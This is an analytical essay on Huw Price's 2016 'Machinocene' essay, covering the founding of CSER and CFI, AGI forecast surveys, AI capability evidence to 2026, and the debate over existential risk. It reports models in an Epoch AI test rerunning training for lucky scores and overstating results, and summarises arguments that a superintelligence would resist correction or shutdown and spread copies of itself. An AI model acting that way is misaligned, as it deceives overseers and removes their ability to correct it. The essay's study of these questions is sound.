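# Huw Price's "Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene" (Aeon, 2016)

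## What the essay says and where it came from

*Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* is an essay of about 900 words by the philosopher Huw Price. The online magazine Aeon published it in the autumn of 2016, when Price held a chair at the University of Cambridge and was academic director of two research centres there. Price argues that people will probably share the planet with machines at least as intelligent as humans before the century ends. He also argues that people will have one chance to manage the change well, and that they know little about which outcome to aim for. "Machinocene" is his word for a coming era shaped by machine intelligence. It is modelled on "Anthropocene", the name the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed in 2000 for the present period, in which human activity is a major force on the Earth.

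### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Price was born in Oxford in 1953 and built his career, much of it in Australia, on the philosophy of time, physics and language before turning to artificial intelligence (AI). In physics he defends the minority view that a quantum measurement can influence what the measured particles did beforehand. In the philosophy of language he is a pragmatist, who asks what a way of talking does for its speakers before asking what it describes. He directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney from 2002 to 2012, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the two Cambridge centres.

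In the summer of 2011, on his way to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalled that when he asked about Tallinn's work, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew of the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could take over its own improvement and far surpass people. But he had never met anyone who considered it so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. By 2013 he had seen no strong case for odds as bad as Tallinn's, but also no compelling reason to be confident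 that people would survive the change in good shape.

Price already knew Martin Rees at Cambridge. Rees, a cosmologist and then Master of Trinity College, had long warned that technology might threaten human survival, and he worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could help bring Rees and Jaan Tallinn together, along with their circles, and the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The centre dates its founding to 2012, though in January 2013 Price was still writing about a project to establish it.

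Price used "existential risks" at the time to mean catastrophic risks to the human species that arise from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanic eruptions because he thought natural dangers were better studied and arguably smaller. Most writers now use the term more widely, for any risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had already defined such risks by their lasting damage to civilisation. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later used the wider sense in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, giving an asteroid strike as his first example.

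AI risk had a poor reputation in the early 2010s, although Alan Turing had spoken about it publicly in the early 1950s and Good had followed some fifteen years later. Price (2024), in *Calling Attention to Elephants*, a memoir of several unpopular causes, described it in 2011 as a fringe topic with a very small community of researchers. When he arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge in February 2012, some people at the host, the university's Centre for Science and Policy, feared that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. Price remarked to Rees in an early conversation that some of the issues they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and answered that this was why the project mattered, since a bad reputation might be keeping people from looking at serious dangers. The founders therefore meant to use CSER to lend neglected topics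 the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters.

These are one participant's memories, published a dozen years later, but they agree with what Price wrote at the time. In 2013 he complained that worry about catastrophe had an image problem and that optimism was easier and perhaps "cooler". He claims only that the Cambridge work "may have played some part" in moving AI risk towards the mainstream.

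The second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), grew out of the first. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant for it from the Leverhulme Trust, based on a proposal that Price had developed with Ó hÉigeartaigh. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described a ten-year centre led by Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, with partner groups at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Its brief was wider than CSER's, covering the opportunities of AI as well as the dangers, and the short term as well as the long term.

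### When Price wrote it

The essay came out between 28 September and 28 October 2016. The most recent news Price mentions is the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced on 28 September. Another magazine, The Long + Short, republished the text on 28 October as *We need the best of human intelligence to make the best of artificial intelligence*. CFI opened on 19 October with a speech by Stephen Hawking.

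Price names two encouraging signs. The first is an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had also helped to found, released it in January 2015, and many thousands of AI researchers and others had signed it by the time Price wrote. The second is the Partnership, a nonprofit. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that its founders wanted to "advance public understanding" of AI and work out best practices. Price argues that the attention these efforts represent is still not enough.

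### The argument in order

Price opens by saying that human-level intelligence already exists in biological form, that science and technology seem to be converging on a non-biological version, and that most AI specialists think this version is more likely than not to arrive this century. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it performs at human level across the full range of tasks people can do. Narrow AI does only one kind of task. Ó hÉigeartaigh's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat a grandmaster but couldn't play checkers.

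Price cites no survey for the forecast, although surveys of experts existed by then. The forecast is also stronger than the University of Cambridge's own wording. Much of the essay's opening repeats, nearly word for word, the university's announcement of CFI from the previous December, which said that "some researchers" suggested human-level AI would come within the century. *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, which the university published for the launch in October 2016, said that "many researchers" took the possibility seriously. Only the essay says that "most" specialists put the chance above even.

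Price next argues that machines "might be much more intelligent than we are". Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through a human birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb, and engineers work under neither limit. A machine far more capable than people in nearly every field is commonly called a superintelligence, though Price does not use the word here. His reasoning makes it implausible that human ability is a natural ceiling, but it does not show that anyone will find a way past it. Price, who had set out a fuller argument in 2013, says only that machines "might" be more intelligent.

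Price relies on the testimony of colleagues to show how large the stakes are. Russell had called the arrival of such machines, for better or worse, "the biggest event in human history", and Rees had observed that choices made in this century could have consequences for the galaxy. Both belonged to CFI, and Rees and Tallinn had founded CSER with Price, as a note under the essay discloses. CSER's founders had set out to lend a doubtful subject the weight of respected names, but because of these ties the essay has less independent support than a reader might assume from the names.

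People have speculated about thinking machines for generations, so Price asks what has changed. He answers that researchers have made real progress in understanding how intelligence works, in brains and in machines, and that AI has become useful enough to have great commercial value. That value draws investment, which he expects to continue and probably to grow. He concludes that people will, one way or another, be "sharing the planet with a lot of non-biological intelligence". This is firmer than the essay's earlier wording, and a chance somewhat better than even does not justify a flat prediction. The prediction is easier to defend if "a lot of non-biological intelligence" includes narrow systems, but then it no longer follows that anything on the scale Russell described is coming.

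Price next makes two brief claims about humanity's position. He says that people have an "obvious common interest" in getting the transition right, and that they must succeed at the first attempt, because they won't get another unless a calamity ends technological civilisation and leaves survivors. At the opening of CFI he called the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event". But people may still be able to correct their mistakes during an event that happens only once. Industrialisation also happened once, over many decades, and governments passed factory laws and clean-air laws during it. Price's claim about the first attempt requires the change to be too fast or too hard to reverse for such corrections, and he gives no argument for either. The common interest is also limited, because people who all want the transition to go well may still disagree about what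 "well" means.

The essay centres on an image that Price borrows from Tallinn, in which humanity leaves for space in a fleet of giant ships. The ships would have to be safe and controllable, and the passengers would need housing and food. Most discussion of AI in 2016 concerned similar matters: safety and near-term effects, such as those on jobs. Price grants that these are crucial. But the travellers would also have to work out where the fleet was going and how to steer it, since there might be "paradise worlds" out there with a great deal of cold, dark space in between.

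The fleet image is apt, because a machine that did exactly what its makers intended would still leave open what they ought to intend, and safety engineering can't answer that question. It also shows a change in Price's emphasis. He ended the 2013 essay with another of Tallinn's comparisons, that preparing for AI is like wearing a seat belt, which is a precaution against a crash. By 2016 he was asking about the destination, a question the new centre's broader brief encouraged. But the fleet image assumes that somebody can set a course. Price was less optimistic about that in 2013, when he wrote that humanity's fast-moving vehicle was in the hands of "a very large and poorly organized committee", with all the children in the back. If that description is more accurate, knowing the best destination is of limited use until people can agree to steer towards it.

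Price sees reasons for optimism, since AI might solve practical problems that defeat human brains. But he says people are "still largely ignorant" about which futures are possible, which are better, and how to reach them. They have some idea which futures to avoid, but the rest are unknown. He writes that only a "peculiarly insouciant optimist" would wait and see.

That conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that study now would fill in some of the map. Someone who isn't an optimist might still favour waiting, on the ground that the machines will be easier to understand once they are nearer. Price later gave a general argument for paying attention to unlikely disasters, under the slogan "big bang, low bar", but it isn't in the Aeon essay. The essay also doesn't name any of the regions to be avoided, describe a scenario, give a probability of disaster or set out a research programme, although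 CFI was about to begin seven projects, including one on the regulation of autonomous weapons. The word "risk" appears only in the notes about affiliations, in the name of Price's other centre. Hawking was much blunter at the opening of CFI, saying that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

Price cites Turing as a historical authority, quoting a 1951 lecture in which Turing thought it probable that machines, once they had begun to think, would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". He also quotes the end of the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, a way of judging whether to credit a machine with human-like intelligence: "We can only see a short distance ahead", but far enough to see plenty of work to do. Price comments that people have now travelled beyond Turing's horizon and will soon pass their own. Both quotations seem milder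 in the essay than in their original context. A few lines further on in the lecture, Turing said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, which Price leaves out. The work Turing meant in 1950 was building such machines, and he had just been discussing whether to start by teaching them chess or English. The quotations are good evidence that the prospect is old and that serious people entertained it, but they give weaker support to the kind of preparation Price recommends.

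Price closes by calling for cooperation, on the ground that the issue is too large for any single institution, company or nation. He then uses the title's word for the only time in the text, writing that "our grandchildren, or their grandchildren" will probably live in a different era, "perhaps more Machinocene than Anthropocene". He does not define the term, and the version in The Long + Short has a title without it. Other writers have used similar words more definitely. A contributor to The Philosophical Salon used "Machinocene" for an age in which machines outmanoeuvre and displace natural beings, as cars displaced horses. The scientist James Lovelock wrote of a "Novacene", and in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, published in Nautilus, held that organic life will never match the speed and sensitivity of its electronic successors. Price's wording leaves open whether machines will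 have replaced us or we will live well among them.

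## Whether and when machines will match human intelligence

### The argument from 2013

The Aeon essay has only one sentence on why machines might surpass the brain. Price explains his reasoning in his 2013 New York Times piece, which makes three claims. The first is that biological constraints and accidents determined the level and shape of human intelligence. The second is that this intelligence is nevertheless essential to people, because it makes them more or less who they are and accounts for their success. The third is that technology is likely to offer a way past the constraints, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

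Price treats the brain as evolution's answer to an optimisation problem. The brain had to keep within the limits on size and power that the Aeon essay mentions, survive a mobile life among hazards, and be reachable by mutation and selection from whatever evolution started with. It has hardly changed for many thousands of years. Price compares it to a Mount Fuji on which people have always lived and from which they dominate the surrounding country. Technology might now reshape that mountain or raise higher ones elsewhere.

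Few people would deny that evolution is full of accidents, or that humans owe their dominance to their brains. Price expects readers to contest his claim about technology. Some object that nobody knows what intelligence is. He gives what he calls a pragmatist's answer, which is to think about what intelligence does. It currently lets humans control their environment much better than any other species can. Price can then ask whether machines might do that job better still, without using the word "intelligence".

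Price gives a similar answer to those who see a fundamental difference between minds and computers. Even if computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, he asks, why would a machine need those abilities to control the Earth more effectively than people do? His example is an automated furniture factory that raises its output by taking over resources that humans need to survive. This answer means his worry doesn't depend on the philosophy of mind, but it also changes the test from whether machines match human intelligence to whether they can take control. A machine could control a great deal while remaining worse than people at most things, or equal people at most professions while controlling very little.

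Price has two more direct replies to sceptics. In the first, which he calls "the blow to the head", he argues that people can inspect the brain, and that anyone who understood how it works would know, at least in principle, how to do the same thing artificially. He grants that biology may already have reached some maximum, or that people may be unable to understand the brain for the foreseeable future. In the second, the "blow from below", he asks sceptics which stage of evolution they think machines could match, such as a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they stop, he asks what biology does next that no machine could do.

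These replies make it hard to argue that machines could not match human intelligence even in principle. They give less support to the claim that technology is *likely* to get past biology, since an engineering problem can be soluble without anyone ever solving it. The blow from below also relies on a single scale of intelligence, but machines have not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Deep Blue played chess better than any human in 1997, when no robot could move about a forest as well as a squirrel. A sceptic could therefore doubt that machines will acquire every human ability without drawing a line at any particular animal.

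Price concludes that he sees no good reason to think intelligence will never escape from the head, or that it won't do so within a time people could reasonably care about. His argument addresses whether machines will ever match human intelligence, but not when. On timing, he only asks whether readers would bet their grandchildren on a long delay, which is a point about the stakes. The essay relies on the opinion of specialists for the timescale of "this century".

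### What specialists expected

The best-known survey available in 2016 was by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the answers four groups gave in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they expected some respondents to resist, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Like Price in 2013, they defined machine intelligence by what it does. They asked for the years by which such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming science continued without major disruption.

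| Group | Replies | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
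| All (median answers) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Price's claim is well supported, and even a little cautious, if the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed count as "AI specialists". In every group, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence fell in the first half of the century. But fewer than a third of those invited replied, and the largest group of respondents came from conferences on building general AI. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who declined, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who hadn't answered and got three more replies, too few to settle whether those who didn't reply were more sceptical. They also left "never" answers out of their averages. Seven people answered "never" for a 50% chance and 28 did for a 90% chance, so the 2075 date for a 90% chance seems more certain than it should.

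The answers also depended on the audience and the wording. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for the field's fiftieth anniversary. It asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much stricter standard than performing most professions, and the audience included students and theoreticians. Still, a majority for "this century" would have been harder to find there. Müller and Bostrom say that they wanted to gauge opinion, and that people tend to predict AI about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked.

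A dispute over such surveys broke out the same autumn Price's essay appeared. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained in MIT Technology Review that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys like this one. For his own poll, he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence one question, about when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

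Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the results of Etzioni's poll and Bostrom's survey agree. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for even human-level machines to become as likely as not, so one would expect most experts to say the same of superintelligence. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years" himself. Bostrom thought the medians in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. Etzioni had not asked about a threat, whereas more than half of the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

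In a short published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed agreement that claims about AI risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said that he and his critics differed on many details and that "time will tell". He did not answer the charge that he had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates.

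I think Dafoe and Russell interpret the numbers better than Etzioni does. But his poll is almost no evidence for or against Price's sentence, because "more than 25 years" covers 2045 as well as 2300, and superintelligence goes beyond the human-level machines Price was writing about. Dafoe and Russell remark that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable, though that also means a quarter of them did not.

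Later surveys have been much larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For that survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers and defined the term as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, but the date was still 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. When Grace and colleagues asked when every *occupation* could be fully automated, however, the median answer was 2116. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that was better at every task ought to be able to do every job. Most specialists agree with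 Price about this century only when the question is about tasks rather than occupations.

### An objection from biology

Predrag Slijepčević, a biologist at Brunel University London, doubts the view of intelligence behind such forecasts. In *Anthropocene, Capitalocene, Machinocene* (2019), he borrows the idea of "instrumental reason" from the Frankfurt School philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno to describe the habit of treating nature as a machine that human reason can analyse and program. He sees the Machinocene as a product of this habit, since people who think of nature as a machine readily expect a mechanical mind to take it over.

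Slijepčević counters this with the work of Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist. Rosen held that every organism, even a bacterium, is an "anticipatory" system. It contains a predictive model of itself and its surroundings, and changes its present state according to what the model predicts rather than responding only to what has already happened. Using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies the relations between structures, Rosen concluded that organisms, unlike machines, can close the loop of causes that produces them. Roughly, a living thing makes and maintains the parts that make and maintain it, whereas a machine depends on an outside builder. Slijepčević infers from this that machines cannot have autonomy, and that the Machinocene, understood as an autonomous mechanical mind, "may be invalid". He notes that defenders of the mechanistic view have criticised Rosen, and hopes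 to answer them by combining Rosen's theory with other work on how organisms organise themselves.

He attributes more to Price than the essay contains. He summarizes Price as saying that AI will dominate nature by the end of the century and that the mechanical mind will replace humanity as the ruling force. But Price wrote of sharing the planet with machines, and of an era "perhaps" more Machinocene than Anthropocene. Lack of autonomy would be a serious difficulty for machines ruling without people, but it matters much less for machines that people keep building, powering and repairing because they are useful.

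Rosen's theory does bear on Price's own argument at one point. If living systems are not computable, as Rosen suspected, then understanding the brain might not show anyone how to reproduce it in a computer, and the point about the blow to the head would not apply. But Price's question about what machines can *do* would remain. Deep Blue chose its moves by working out positions that had not yet arisen, which is a narrow kind of anticipation. A follower of Rosen can answer that programmers put the model there, and that the computer had no model of itself as a living thing does. Neither point, if true, would make the computer play worse. To show a limit on what machines can do, Slijepčević would need to name a task that requires a closed causal loop, and he does not. His argument is stronger against calling machines alive, or independent of their makers, than against expecting them to match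 people at work.

### What machines could do by December 2026

Ten years after the essay, there is direct evidence about AI performance, though most of it concerns computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first find out how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks. They then fit a curve to an AI system's results to predict its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Task length here means the time skilled people need, not how long the AI system runs.

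OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published an update that included much longer tasks. By then, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

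METR qualifies what a long time horizon shows. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and those in its main suite are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The human times are for a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Models did worse on the tasks requiring judgment that METR added for its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal notes that METR rated one recent model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, borderline acceptable at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below an acceptable standard.

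Results from ordinary work suggest the same thing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI to estimate the time horizon for an 80% success rate. His estimates were about 16 minutes for one company and nine for the other, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's figures aren't comparable with a 50% time horizon, because an 80% success rate is much harder to reach, and the extrapolated estimates come from a general index of AI ability rather than METR's own trials. His figures are still a good reason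 not to assume that AI performs as well in everyday work as it does on benchmarks.

Research on AI itself matters most for the timing, because Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that can do it unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this by giving two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised processors to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer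 models that already knew the paper, including GPT-6 Astra, did better but still did not fully match the human method. The test covers only one invention, but the newer models' results suggest that having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined one leading company from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.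 METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

These results are probably uneven because of how developers train models. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A computer can often check whether a program runs or a proof is correct. As Newsroom America explains, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. The answer to Price's question about what machines can do therefore depends on the kind of work, and when machines will match human intelligence depends on how far their skill at easily checked tasks carries over to other tasks.

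### Forecasts and grandchildren

People who follow the field closely interpret this evidence very differently. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI, may be less than a year away. The title of his article names 2027, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could appear. Naam thinks the forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly misleading. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real tasks its models could finish reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

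The early date requires the speed-up at Anthropic to continue until machines need no human researchers, and Epoch AI's experiment suggests that in October 2026 machines still lacked some of the abilities this would require. The 2023 survey's median date of 2047 is much later, but the researchers surveyed answered before any of the results from 2025 and 2026 existed.

Price wrote that "our grandchildren, or their grandchildren" would probably live in the new era. Someone who read that at the age of 40 will be 51 in 2027 and 71 in 2047. Price could be right about the century even if both dates are wrong by decades. But his phrase suggests that the change will come in our descendants' lifetimes, and many of the essay's first readers will probably still be alive in 2047. An era shaped by machines might take longer to establish than the machines themselves, so the grandchildren may still be the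 first to live entirely within it, while their grandparents would live through the transition.

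## Why prepare now rather than wait

Price's case for acting early doesn't rely on an exact date. He thinks only a "peculiarly insouciant optimist" would wait and see, whether the machines are ten years away or eighty. His case depends on two premises, that people could not undo a serious mistake and that preparing makes one less likely. Price asserts the first, writing that we need to "nail it the first time round", and takes the second for granted. Other writers have since argued about both.

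### One chance or many

The usual argument that we have only one chance to get AI right concerns a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical review of common objections to worrying about extinction. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so its goals may differ from theirs. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gathers resources. It would therefore have reason to resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. If it were far more capable than they were, it would probably succeed, and they would have no second chance to get its goals right.

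Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reply in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023) that people would have many chances to stop. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A machine could do without us only in an economy automated from mining to chip-making, and each major step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could reconsider. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise that it depends on people and therefore to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

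Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives would offer little protection, and they put more trust in the earlier decision whether to build it. Once built, the machine might make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, hack into weapons systems and leave copies of itself in many places. But to prevent this, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in time and all refrain from building it. Large models have already shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in March 2023.

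This reply works partly because it assumes the machine has whatever ability it needs. Skill at planning and persuasion is not enough to build a chip factory, and a machine that relied on factories run by people would have to keep those people cooperative for years. Even so, the checkpoints are less secure than Richards and colleagues suggest, because nobody has the job of watching them. A company that automates a mine to save money has no reason to ask how that affects humanity's bargaining position.

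A weaker version of Price's premise doesn't depend on superintelligence. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Price quotes their explanation that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that early decisions can heavily constrain later ones. For example, an army that has organised itself around an AI system can't easily give it up. Path dependence is a good reason to start early, but since it usually makes changing course difficult rather than impossible, it gives little reason to think that people will get only one attempt.

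### Whether early work helps

The second premise faces what students of technology call the Collingridge dilemma: the effects of a technology are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are apparent it is often too late to change them. The risk of acting too late supports Price, but the difficulty of prediction is a reason to wait. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* applies the dilemma to AI and recommends looking five to 15 years ahead, where effects may be close enough to foresee but not yet entrenched. Even effects that close are hard to foresee. Price's essay does not anticipate the chatbots that set off the public argument of 2023, though they were only about six years away when he wrote it.

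Richards and colleagues say that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as a forecast reaches further ahead, making it impractical to plan around. This is a serious objection to detailed plans for controlling machines that nobody has designed, but a weaker one to building institutions that can respond to surprises or training people who will understand the machines when they come. It also applies only partly to Price's main request in 2016, because people can discuss which futures are worth having without knowing how the machines will work.

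### The critics of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. In a June editorial, the journal Nature responded that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues identify two main objections in the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings investment to technology firms, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. The second is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and exclude others.

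Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to do whatever harm a rogue machine might do, and much sooner. They argued that the greatest dangers in the past have come from people who used technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to do the same. The rules those executives proposed would strengthen their hold. Lazar and colleagues also doubted that the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, because executives who believed this ought to shut their data centres at once. If the danger instead depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, they argued, the harms already under way were more urgent.

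Richards and colleagues gave the most careful version of the argument about attention, which is that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. They think that work on present problems, such as AI that manipulates people, also helps prevent a later catastrophe, whereas rules written for a superintelligence may do nothing for present problems or make them worse. Limits on the open release of models, for instance, might make AI systems harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few firms monopolise the market.

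Nature's editors wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, but the other critics do not recommend waiting. Lazar and colleagues want people to take precautions against risks that have not yet appeared. Richards and colleagues support continuing some research on extinction and object only to making extinction a global priority. Price did not ask for that in 2016. He called for thought about the long term in addition to work on safety and jobs. The critics therefore have a much weaker case against his essay than against making extinction the top priority, where their case is strong.

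More recent critics have mostly kept to this position. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the "outsized attention" that general AI and superintelligence receive while existing models need governing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still to understand the existential one. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) instead disputes how likely the risk is, re-examining each link in the argument of two 2025 works that predicted superintelligence would destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

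### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The items about existential risk made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction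 for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop.

These experiments measured readers' opinions, but Nature's editors were worried about governments and companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. The evidence on institutions is indirect. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) cites Erich Grunewald's finding that attention and resources for present-day AI ethics grew during 2023, after the open letters on extinction and a pause. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, which ChatGPT's success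 explains more simply.

But ChatGPT drew attention to every question about AI, so nobody knows how much more attention ethics research might have gained without the talk of extinction. The reviewers aren't neutral either. Häggström says his heart is mostly on the safety side, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause. The critics have not shown that the distraction is real, and the only good evidence against it concerns individual readers.

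### Big bang, low bar

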